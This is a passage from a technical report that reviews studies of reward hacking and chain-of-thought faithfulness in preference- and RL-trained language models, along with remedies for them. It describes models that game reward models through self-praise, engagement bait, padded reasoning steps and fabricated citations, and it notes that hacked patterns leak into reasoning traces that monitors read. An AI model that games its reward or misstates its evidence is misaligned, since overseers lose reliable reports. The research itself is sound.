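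Even the accuracy gap at 7 billion parameters, which is too large to be chance, cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone, because GRPO learned from answer checks on the model's own fresh solutions, while DPO learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave both methods fresh solutions and the same answer check, online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. At 14 billion parameters, the two methods differed by only three questions, and both reached 88.5% when each model took a majority vote over several solutions.

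### The link between steps and answers after DPO

Wang and colleagues write in their survey that SFT and DPO could weaken faithfulness. The evidence comes from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They tested three public versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained with SFT, and a chat model trained with both SFT and DPO. Each version saw four worked examples before answering. The six tasks covered addition, multiplication, GSM8K word problems and three kinds of logic question.

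To measure how much the answer depended on the steps, Bao and colleagues kept the instruction the same and replaced the chain of thought. They supplied a correct chain on four tasks and a corrupted one on all six. The corrupted chains had random digits in the calculations or some of the logical statements negated. They then kept the chain the same and changed the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct. If the answer depended entirely on the steps, changing the instruction would have no effect. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

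| Version | Effect of changing the steps | Effect of changing the instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.4 | 11.1 | 31.3% |
| After SFT | 17.9 | 15.6 | 30.0% |
| After SFT and DPO | 13.8 | 6.6 | 27.5% |

The survey mentions only half of this result. The DPO model's answers depended about a quarter less on the reasoning steps than the SFT model's did, but they also depended less than half as much on the instruction. The second change is an improvement, since a model that follows its own reasoning should not change its answer because somebody suggests another one. Relative to the instruction, the steps mattered more after DPO than before.

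The size of the loss also varied between tasks. On GSM8K, the effect of changing the steps fell from 49.0 points after SFT to 41.7 after DPO. The maximum possible effect is 50 points, because it is the average of the gain from correct steps and the drop from corrupted ones, which together cannot exceed 100. The DPO model's answers to word problems therefore still largely followed the steps it was given. In multiplication, the effect fell from 9.1 points to 2.6, so the DPO model's answers hardly depended on the steps.

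This is direct evidence about preference training, but it comes from one DPO model trained as a general chat assistant. It also shows how the model responds to steps somebody else supplied, which may differ from how it uses its own. A similar test before and after training on pairs of mathematics solutions would be needed to show whether the kind of preference matters.

The evidence on the quality of the steps is weaker still. Paul and colleagues read 100 chains and judged whether each was relevant to the question. On one set of questions, 77% were relevant after DPO and 74% after SFT. On another, 59% were relevant after DPO and 54% after SFT. Differences this small could easily arise by chance in a sample of that size. The DPO model's failed chains usually had invalid steps or steps with too little information to support the answer.

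### Right answers with unsupported steps

Two studies of verifiable rewards show more clearly how training can improve answers while damaging the reasoning behind them. Both call reasoning faithful when a source text supports it. This is closer to step validity than to faithfulness as this report uses the term, because a model can write a well-supported explanation for an answer it reached another way.

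In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small models questions about a passage that contained the answer. On NewsQA, which uses news articles, the passage supported 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, but it supported every sentence in only 6.0% of the model's reasoning chains. The second measure is very strict because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole chain. If each sentence independently had a 21% chance of being unsupported, only about 6% of 12-sentence chains would pass. When the researchers counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39.1% of the chains passed.

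The researchers also tested whether unsupported steps lead to other errors when the final answer is correct. For each such case, GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the unsupported step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These figures overstate the typical risk, because the researchers kept only the question that produced the most errors out of five candidates for each case. Still, they show that an unsupported step can reflect a misreading of the passage that leads to wrong answers to other questions.

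Nie and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On NewsQA, the share of supported answers rose during training while the share of fully supported chains fell. They report this decline only as a curve for one model on one benchmark. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of supported answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3% for this model but fell from 90.1% to 81.8% for Qwen3-1.7B.

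FaithRL rewards individual sentences. If the final answer is wrong, every token receives a reward of −1. If it is right, a detector gives +1 to each sentence that the passage supports and −1 to each unsupported one. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the text before it, so that training can compare two chains with the same sound opening. The method penalises repetitive and uninformative sentences, because a model could otherwise collect rewards for true statements that do not help.

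After FaithRL training, the share of unsupported sentences behind the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers on NewsQA fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Its average answer score across the five benchmarks, based on word overlap with the reference answers, rose from 44.9 to 62.3. The average share of supported answers was 79.8% with the full method but 67.2% without the new continuations, barely above its starting point.

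*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found a larger effect with a model that searches for guidelines and research abstracts, summarises the evidence with citations, and then answers a medical question. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on well-supported examples. They then used GRPO with a reward either for the correct answer alone or for a correct answer with support for every claim.

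The table shows average accuracy on four medical benchmarks and two measures of the evidence summaries. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or the cited source does not support it. Completeness runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the model's claims match a list drawn up by physicians. The 14-billion-parameter model is a larger model included for comparison.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Completeness |
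|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, SFT | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| 7 billion, answer reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 7 billion, answer and support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| 14 billion, SFT | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14 billion, answer reward only | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |
| 14 billion, answer and support | 78.4% | 4.3% | 85.1 |

With the answer reward alone, accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points at both sizes, but the share of fabricated claims roughly doubled. Completeness fell by 6.4 points in the smaller model and 7.3 in the larger one, so doubling the number of parameters did not prevent the reasoning from getting worse.

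One example concerns a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The model trained only on answers recommended the right drugs, but wrote that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a named trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The model had not retrieved the trial, so the number came from memory. The answer reward could not penalise this error because the recommendation was correct.

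Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone, 8.4 for the SFT model and 16.6 for the model that had to support its claims. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because it measures how changing the evidence affects the answer. The smaller drop in the model trained on answers alone suggests that the answer reward taught it to rely less on the retrieved documents. The researchers point out, however, that their training enforces support for the written claims, not a causal link between the evidence and the decision.

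Neither study used preference feedback, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but the underlying problem does. Preference pairs labelled by final answer also give no credit for supported steps, and a reward model given only the response cannot penalise a false statement in the trace. Labels from people or AI judges who read the reasoning could correct this, but only if the labellers check the reasoning against the sources. The false statement about the heart drug named a real trial and gave precise statistics, so a labeller who did not look up the trial might well have preferred it to a more cautious summary.

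It is also unclear whether answer-based rewards always reduce faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which training with verifiable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Yet in Basu and Chakraborty's own tests, deleting a step from a GSM8K solution changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because the first is a change in a model during training, while the second comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

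Some researchers reward reasoning for its effect on the answer. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra reward:

extra reward = tanh(average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens with the chain − the same average without it)

The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If the correct answer is a single token and the chain raises its probability from 10% to 50%, the difference is 1.61 and the reward is 0.92. Adding this reward to the usual answer and format rewards improved accuracy on logic problems. The added reward encourages chains that influence the answer, whether or not they are true. Solution B to the pencil problem would probably earn a high reward, since its invalid step ends in the correct number.

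*CASE* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of cause and effect. It uses training to strengthen the causal link between reasoning steps and answers, constrains the output's structure, and reports more faithful reasoning with no loss of accuracy.

### Model size and faithfulness

Small models may depend more on their written steps because they are less likely to have worked out the answer before writing them. This would explain why the classifiers of Boppana and colleagues could detect the answer only late in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also had another language model read each chain as it developed and report when the text pointed to an answer. In smaller models, the internal classifier had a smaller advantage over this reader, especially in the first half of the reasoning, so the text more accurately reflected the model's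 progress towards an answer.

Question difficulty, rather than model size itself, may explain this. Even the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no such mismatch on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require several steps of reasoning. The comparison between sizes used only the easier general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, because the smaller models performed too poorly on GPQA. A small model might behave like a large one on questions that are equally easy for it.

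The step-deletion test supports the same conclusion. In six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting one step from a GSM8K solution changed the answer 55% of the time on average, compared with 4% to 9% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the task was to decide whether a film review was positive, the figure for the small models was also low, at 8%. But Aravindan and Kejriwal showed that small models are also bad at recovering from damaged reasoning. Some of the answers may therefore have changed because the small models couldn't replace a missing step that a larger model could fill in.

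In tests with planted hints, however, Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged the hint, across 12 models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Size, measured as the number of parameters a model uses for each token, explained only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged hints in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases. Differences in training seem to matter more than size, although 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship with size.

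The study also provides little evidence about small models, since only two of the 12 clearly qualify. OLMo-3-7B-Think acknowledged hints in 56.9% of cases and Nemotron-Nano-9B in 60.9%, both below the overall rate of 69.7%. The ranking within the OLMo family depends on the classifier. The 32-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the 7-billion one under the main AI judge, but a lower rate under the other classifier (71.9% versus 80.2%).

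These findings do not contradict those of Boppana and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. A small model may depend on its reasoning steps to reach an answer and still not mention a hint that influenced it. Differences in method may also explain why earlier results conflict. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, some researchers found that faithfulness rises with model size up to about 13 billion parameters and then falls, while others found that larger models are generally more faithful.

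Small models may also be more sensitive to further training. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning changed faithfulness more in Llama-3-8B-Instruct than in GPT-4. In the smaller model, training on commonsense or medical questions generally made the answers less dependent on the reasoning. The paper suggests that larger models keep more of their previous behaviour because they need smaller parameter changes to learn a new task.

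## Reward hacking in step-by-step reasoning

When Chen and colleagues rewarded a medical model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its share of fabricated claims roughly doubled. The training worked if the aim was only to get correct recommendations, but if doctors were meant to be able to check those recommendations against the cited evidence, the model received the reward without meeting that aim.

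Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what developers wanted it to measure, or while making that worse. To test for it, researchers track both the reward and a separate measure of quality that isn't used in training. If the reward keeps rising during training while the separate measure falls, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Baldo and colleagues use external benchmarks as the separate measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger "gold" model in place of people, first to label the preference pairs that train a smaller reward model, and later to judge the policy trained against that smaller model.

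Reward hacking becomes more common with training because it scores well, whereas ordinary mistakes should become rarer. If a small model writes 9 × 4 = 15 because it calculates badly, the error doesn't raise its score.

Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward can score just as highly on new prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward won't reveal the problem. The two can occur together, though, because a reward model can itself overfit. When Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on more than a million preference pairs, it overfitted and the policies trained against it got worse.

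*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the forms of reward hacking that researchers have reported in reasoning. They include reasoning without solving the problem, writing too few steps or making them too short, repeating meaningless text, and reaching the right answer through wrong logic, as in Solution B to the pencil problem.

### A planted flaw

Bhaskar and colleagues studied reward hacking by deliberately putting a flaw into the reward for their warm-started Llama-3.1-8B models. During GRPO, they added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward-model score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows how many outputs contained the word.

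| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model exploited the flaw sooner, but by the end there was almost no difference. Both columns rise suddenly because GRPO compares eight responses to the same request, so the bonus matters only when some of them contain the word and others do not. If each response independently has a 1% chance of containing it, only about 8% of groups include at least one that does. At 15%, about 73% of groups do. Early progress therefore depends on a few samples that happen to contain the word, and with one reported run of each kind, the thinking model's earlier rise could be partly chance. The experiment also measured only how often the word appeared, not whether the responses got worse.

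Bhaskar and colleagues then looked for signs of hacking under the ordinary reward by comparing the two models' responses on AlpacaEval and WildBench before and after GRPO. They looked for engagement bait, which is a closing line that invites the user to continue, such as an offer to explain more. They also looked for self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response".

| Change during GRPO | Without thinking | With thinking |
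|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses ending in engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses containing self-praise | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Thinking did not affect the growth in length, but it made the other changes less about formatting and more about phrases that praise the response or prolong the conversation. These changes suggest reward hacking but do not prove it, because a longer response may contain useful detail and both models' chat scores rose a great deal over the same training. However, the AI judges that gave those scores may reward some of the same features as the reward model.

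Training with a weaker reward model of the same size gave a clearer warning of reward hacking. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the thinking model with ArmoRM instead of their usual reward model, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 29.7% to 43.3%, but its creative writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3 and its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9. With the usual reward model, all three rose. AlpacaEval alone would not have revealed the problem, so the reliability of a test for hacking depends on the quality of the independent measure.

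### Patterns that spread into the reasoning

Baldo and colleagues tracked reward hacking over 200 training steps of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model has 35 billion parameters, so it is not strictly small, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. In one task it replied to patients as a clinical counsellor, and in the other it wrote short stories. Each task had its own reward model, trained on human preferences, and its own external benchmark.

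With the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising in both tasks, but the benchmark score peaked and then fell. By the end, it had dropped from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in story writing.

The outputs also grew more alike. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that starts with "Okay" does no harm, but a counsellor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical. The counselling benchmark scores natural, unformulaic communication separately, and this score fell the most, from 3.29 at the model's best point to 2.52 at the end of training.

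Similar patterns appeared in the reasoning, although the reward model did not score it. The story prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. The forum's name appeared in 1% of reasoning traces at the start of training and 59% by the end.

Baldo and colleagues suggest that rewarded patterns transfer because the model bases each response on its reasoning. Shared credit could also contribute, since training reinforces the whole trace before a high-scoring story, even if naming the forum did nothing to improve the story. The experiment does not show whether naming the forum helped. Hacking still had side effects on the reasoning, even though the reasoning was hidden from the reward model. People who monitor a model by reading its traces may learn less from formulaic reasoning about how the model reached a particular response.

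### Penalties that change during training

To counter these patterns, Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize, which adds penalties to the reward while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, along with their reward-model scores and whether each one scored above its group's average.
2. It looks for undesirable patterns among the high-scoring outputs and describes them as possible penalties. At most one new penalty takes effect each time, and it needs evidence from at least two prompts.
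3. A smaller judge model checks every new output against all the current penalties. Each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. A penalty expires when none of the sampled outputs triggers it any more.

Suppose a counselling reply scores 1.2 but opens with "Okay" and asks several questions at once. If the penalties for these two habits total 1.0, its reward falls to 0.2. A plainer reply that scores 0.6 and incurs no penalty then has the higher reward, so training favours it.

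In counselling, the method found 20 patterns. Without penalties, over 90% of the final model's replies to new conversations showed at least one pattern, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The most common patterns did not disappear completely, so their penalties stayed in place until the end.

| Task | Best benchmark score, no penalties | Final benchmark score, no penalties | Final benchmark score, with penalties |
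|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final model trained with penalties did better than the best checkpoint trained without them, so stopping the ordinary training at its peak would not have done as well. One concern is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, but a different judge, Kimi K3, gave a similar result. Its scores for the model trained without penalties fell from 3.85 to 3.54, while the final model trained with penalties scored 4.06.

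The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 preference pairs from outputs during training. Each preferred response had a high score and triggered no penalty, while each rejected response triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training examples.

The policy also hacked the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, and the harmful patterns were mostly different from before. Retraining the reward model can remove known flaws, but the policy then exploits others. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, since the old and new reward models chose the preferred response in 78.5% and 78.6% of test pairs, respectively.

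Training on whole conversations did not prevent hacking either. The policy exchanged up to four replies with a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when the policy repeated itself, but the benchmark score still declined. Dynalize helped in this setting and with the retrained reward model. Its main limitation is that it can penalise a pattern only after the pattern has appeared in the outputs.

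### Limiting the value of a high score

A simpler remedy is to put a ceiling on the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each new response with a reference response to the same prompt:

training reward = sigmoid(r(new response) − r(reference response))

The training reward is the reward model's estimate, by the Bradley–Terry formula, of the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response, so it cannot exceed 1. If the two responses' scores start out equal, raising the new response's score by 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward. Going from 4 points ahead to 6 adds only 0.016, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Extreme scores are also the least reliable. The estimated probabilities agreed well with an AI judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but beyond that the new responses' win rate with the judge dropped.

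Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on chat data with PPO, using either the plain reward-model score or the bounded reward. They then compared each model with the pre-PPO model on AlpacaEval, adjusting for length. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the plain score won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%. The best checkpoint from each run won 70.5% with the plain score and 69.4% with the bounded reward. The bounded reward therefore prevented a collapse and made the choice of stopping point matter less, but it did not produce a better model than stopping the plain-score run in time.

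In the same set-up, GRPO did not lead to hacking even without the limit. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no value function for extreme rewards to disrupt. This result does not show that GRPO is safe in general, since Baldo and colleagues found hacking with a variant of it.

### Discounting unreliable comparisons

Ono and colleagues focus on scoring errors that put a response on the wrong side of its group's average, because GRPO then changes its probability in the wrong direction. A reward model computes its score from a vector that represents the response, using the weights of its last layer. The researchers calculate how much these weights would have to change to move a response across the average:

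margin = size of the advantage / distance between the response's vector and the group's average vector

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε / margin, where ε is the size of change they want to guard against. For example, if two responses are both at a distance of 2 and have advantages of 1 and 0.2, their margins are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage falls from 1 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to −0.2, so training now makes the second response slightly less likely. The method needs no extra reward models and adds almost no training time.

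The researchers tested it on summaries and general requests. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's output higher than a human-written reference response. The GRPO columns use a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and policy | After SFT | GRPO | GRPO with adjusted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
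| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On general requests, ordinary GRPO made both models worse, while the adjusted version improved them. The adjustment made a large difference to the smallest model's summaries. It did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B's summaries, where a competing method reached 78.3%, and the gain for Qwen2.5 3B is within the variation between runs. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same gold-model win rate that they report, which may inflate the results for all of the trained models.

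Neither this study nor the one on bounded rewards tested step-by-step solutions. Both remedies act on the score of a whole output, so developers could apply them to outputs that contain reasoning, but doing so would not show which steps were wrong.

The adjustment also does not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced β to 0.001, the quality of the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries collapsed both with and without the adjustment.

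### A claim that cautious training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy close to the reference policy during DPO makes later online training more prone to reward hacking, even though a KL penalty might be expected to guard against it. They trained Qwen3-14B, a larger comparison model, by DPO on general chat preferences with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and measured answer accuracy throughout.

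Their measure of hacking compares the growth of the reward with the growth of accuracy:

gap = reward / starting reward − accuracy / starting accuracy

A positive gap means the reward has grown faster than accuracy. Over the training run, the positive gaps added up to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three values of β, so the most cautious setting appeared to produce the most hacking.

This evidence has several problems. Three results can fall in six orders, so they would rise steadily by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of training, and the totals ignore negative values. With the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. The researchers add a tiny constant to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, and a gap of that size suggests that one of the starting values was practically zero. The totals may therefore reflect division by the starting values more than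 any difference in hacking.

The proposed explanation is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, and that a policy with less varied outputs is easier to push towards outputs that the reward model misjudges. But the three policies had almost the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82. In theory, a larger β should instead raise entropy, because it keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference policy rather than concentrating it on the highest-scoring outputs. The derivation in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to prove.

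β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so the three runs differed in both stages, and even a reliable difference in their results could not be attributed to DPO. The researchers recommend keeping β below about 1.08, but they derived this limit from a curve with three adjustable parameters fitted to three points. They acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly by construction and call for tests with more values of β. The experiment gives no good reason to expect cautious DPO to cause hacking.

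### When every step earns a reward

A process reward model gives direct feedback on each step, but it can create a new incentive to write more steps. If the step scores are positive and training adds them up, each extra step increases the total reward.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this kind of reward hacking. In its set-up, a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1. A correct solution to the pencil problem with two sound steps, each scoring 0.95, would earn 6.9. A solution with eight true but useless sentences, such as "A box holds 12 pencils", and a wrong answer would earn 7.2 if each sentence scored 0.9.

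PPO training that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps, without working anything out. Each of these steps scored above 0.9. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.4.

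The process reward model's training labels probably contributed to the reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had a model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step like "Understand pattern" does not prevent a later step from solving the problem, so it can easily count as correct. These labels came from answer checks rather than human preferences, but human labels would create the same incentive if people marked harmless steps as correct and training rewarded the sum of the step scores.

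Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated text, then tried simple corrections for length, either subtracting a fixed amount for each step or dividing the reward by length. With either correction, a padded solution could still score higher than the original. They proposed two alternatives.

Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 receives 0 and one that scores 0.3 receives −0.5. The policy therefore cannot increase its reward by adding good steps.

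Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets zero. For four steps with scores a, b, c and d, the total is (a − b) + (b − c) + c + 0 = a. The total remains the first step's score however many steps the policy adds.

Combining the two methods gave an accuracy of 31.4%, less than one percentage point above the answer check alone. In this experiment, the two methods mainly stopped the step scores from lowering accuracy.

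Another option is to make the step rewards conditional on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method for programming that counts step rewards only when the code passes its execution check. FaithRL likewise rewards supported sentences only when the final answer is correct. This stops a long wrong solution from outscoring a short correct one. But if the step rewards are added up, a long correct solution still outscores a short one.

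### Step rewards that add up to zero

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, proposed a correction with a stronger guarantee. They subtract the average step reward of a solution from each of its steps:

corrected step reward = step reward − average step reward in the same solution

Suppose each good step earns 1, each bad step earns −1 and a correct answer earns 1. A correct solution with two good steps earns 3, while a wrong solution with five good steps and one bad one earns 4. The correction subtracts a solution's average step reward from the reward for each of its steps. In the wrong solution, the average is 4/6, or 0.67, so each good step now earns 0.33 and the bad step earns −1.67. The six step rewards add up to zero. The correct solution's step rewards also add up to zero, but it still earns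 1 for its answer, so its total is 1 and the wrong solution's is 0.

Subtracting the average step score from each step's score always leaves a sum of zero. The total reward of a complete solution then depends only on its answer, so padding cannot raise it. The individual steps still have different rewards, which an algorithm such as PPO can use to assign credit. Standard GRPO gives each solution a single score, so the subtraction would cancel the step rewards completely.

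Forbes and colleagues tested for this incentive in an existing dataset of about 84,000 chains of thought answering 5,750 questions. Each step is labelled 1 or −1. When they added these labels to the answer reward, 10.6% of the chains had the highest total for their question, and almost a third of those gave a wrong answer. The dataset therefore contains long, plausible chains that would receive more reward than correct ones.

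The correction removed all of these cases, as did a second method that adjusts the step rewards only as much as needed to keep correct solutions ranked highest. The subtraction method's success follows from the arithmetic and would have occurred with any dataset. The researchers did not train a policy, so the test does not show whether a model would learn to write such chains, or whether it would reason better with the correction than with an answer check alone.

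They also report that Delta failed, since 13.5% of the chains got top scores under it despite having wrong answers. But this result depends on the size of the rewards. Delta's total is the first step's score plus the answer reward. In this dataset, a wrong solution with a good first step earns 1, while a correct solution with a bad first step earns −1 + 1 = 0. With Gao and colleagues' weights, a wrong solution could earn at most 1 and a correct one would earn at least 5, so a wrong solution could never outscore a correct one.

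### Combining step scores into one reward

For GRPO, developers have to turn the step scores into a single number. They can use the average, the lowest or the highest score. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, proposed a weighted average with a length penalty:

reward = weighted average of the step scores / ln(number of steps + e)

Here e is about 2.72. If every step scores 0.9, a solution earns 0.69 with one step, 0.44 with 5 steps and 0.29 with 20. Adding steps therefore lowers the reward, but this could encourage the opposite hack of writing too few steps. The separate reward for a correct answer, which carries more weight in training, partly protects against this.

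The weights favour early steps and steps with high scores. Li and colleagues intend this to emphasise the most important steps, but it also hides mistakes. With their settings, two steps that score 0.9 and 0.1 have a weighted average of 0.88, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A solution can therefore contain a clearly bad step and lose very little of its score.

They applied the method to two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The stronger one, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500. Its average AIME solution shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. Accuracy, an independent measure, rose, so there is no sign of the collapse Gao and colleagues saw.

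Li and colleagues also used the other model to compare five ways of combining the scores. Accuracy barely improved with the highest score. Solutions grew longer during training with the lowest, average or highest score, but shorter with the weighted average. None of the five versions used an ordinary average with the length penalty, so the comparison does not show whether the weights or the penalty made the difference.

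The researchers also report better reasoning, but they measured it with process-reward scores, the same kind of score that training rewarded. On AIME, this score rose from 0.24 to 0.31 for the stronger model. A policy that had learned to write steps that score well without being sound could show the same increase.

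## The size of the policy and of the reward model

The experiments on reward hacking paired policies and reward models of many sizes, so differences between their results could come from either model. Some researchers have varied one size while holding the other fixed, which helps show whether a smaller policy gains less from training, whether it exploits flaws in the reward more or less often, and whether the reward model's size matters more than the policy's.

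### What a weak policy can learn from its own solutions

Training on sampled solutions can only reinforce what the policy already generates. Suppose a policy generates 16 solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. If each solution has a 0.5% chance of being correct, only about 8% of the groups of 16 contain a correct one, and the rest provide no training signal for GRPO. If the chance is 30%, almost every group contains both correct and incorrect solutions.

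A reward model can give each of 16 wrong solutions a different score, so training always has a difference to learn from. But the highest-scoring solution is still wrong, and training reinforces whatever raised its score, which might be a sounder first step or just a tidier layout.

In *rSIM*, Chen, Li and Niu (2025) used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved, but the reward for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose to about 0.3 and then suddenly dropped to zero. Before training, the solutions from the 0.5-billion-parameter models contained none of the key words that the researchers used to identify strategies, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into parts. They explain the failure by arguing that reinforcement learning can make a strategy more frequent but cannot supply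 one that the model never uses.

The collapse does not fit this explanation well. If the policy had nothing to reinforce, its reward should have stayed flat, but it rose to 0.3 and then fell. The smallest model was also trained at four times the learning rate of the 7-billion-parameter model, which could have made its training unstable. Llama 3.2 1B failed to converge under GRPO too, although it already solved 31% of MATH problems and so had plenty of correct solutions to learn from.

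GRPO can also fail with a larger model. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K with verifiable rewards. The model scored 0.4% after GRPO but 91.8% after a simpler algorithm with the same learning rate and batch size. A single collapsed run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

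Chen, Li and Niu's remedy provides better support for their explanation. They added a second small model, the planner, which picks one of nine strategies before each reasoning step, and trained the two models together. With a planner of its own size, Llama 3.2 1B reached 57.0% on MATH. Qwen2.5-0.5B was about as accurate as the untrained Qwen2.5-14B. So the small models could learn to use strategies they did not produce unprompted. The training also mattered, because Llama's accuracy fell to 27.4% when an untrained 3-billion-parameter model chose the strategies.

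### When a small policy can do without the KL penalty

Xu also found that whether the KL penalty helped depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well without it, reaching 74.4% on GSM8K and 57.5% on a harder subset of MATH, with most of the improvement in the first 50 updates. A larger comparison model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, benefited from the penalty. Xu's explanation is that staying close to the reference policy helps more when that policy already reasons well, because there is useful behaviour to preserve.

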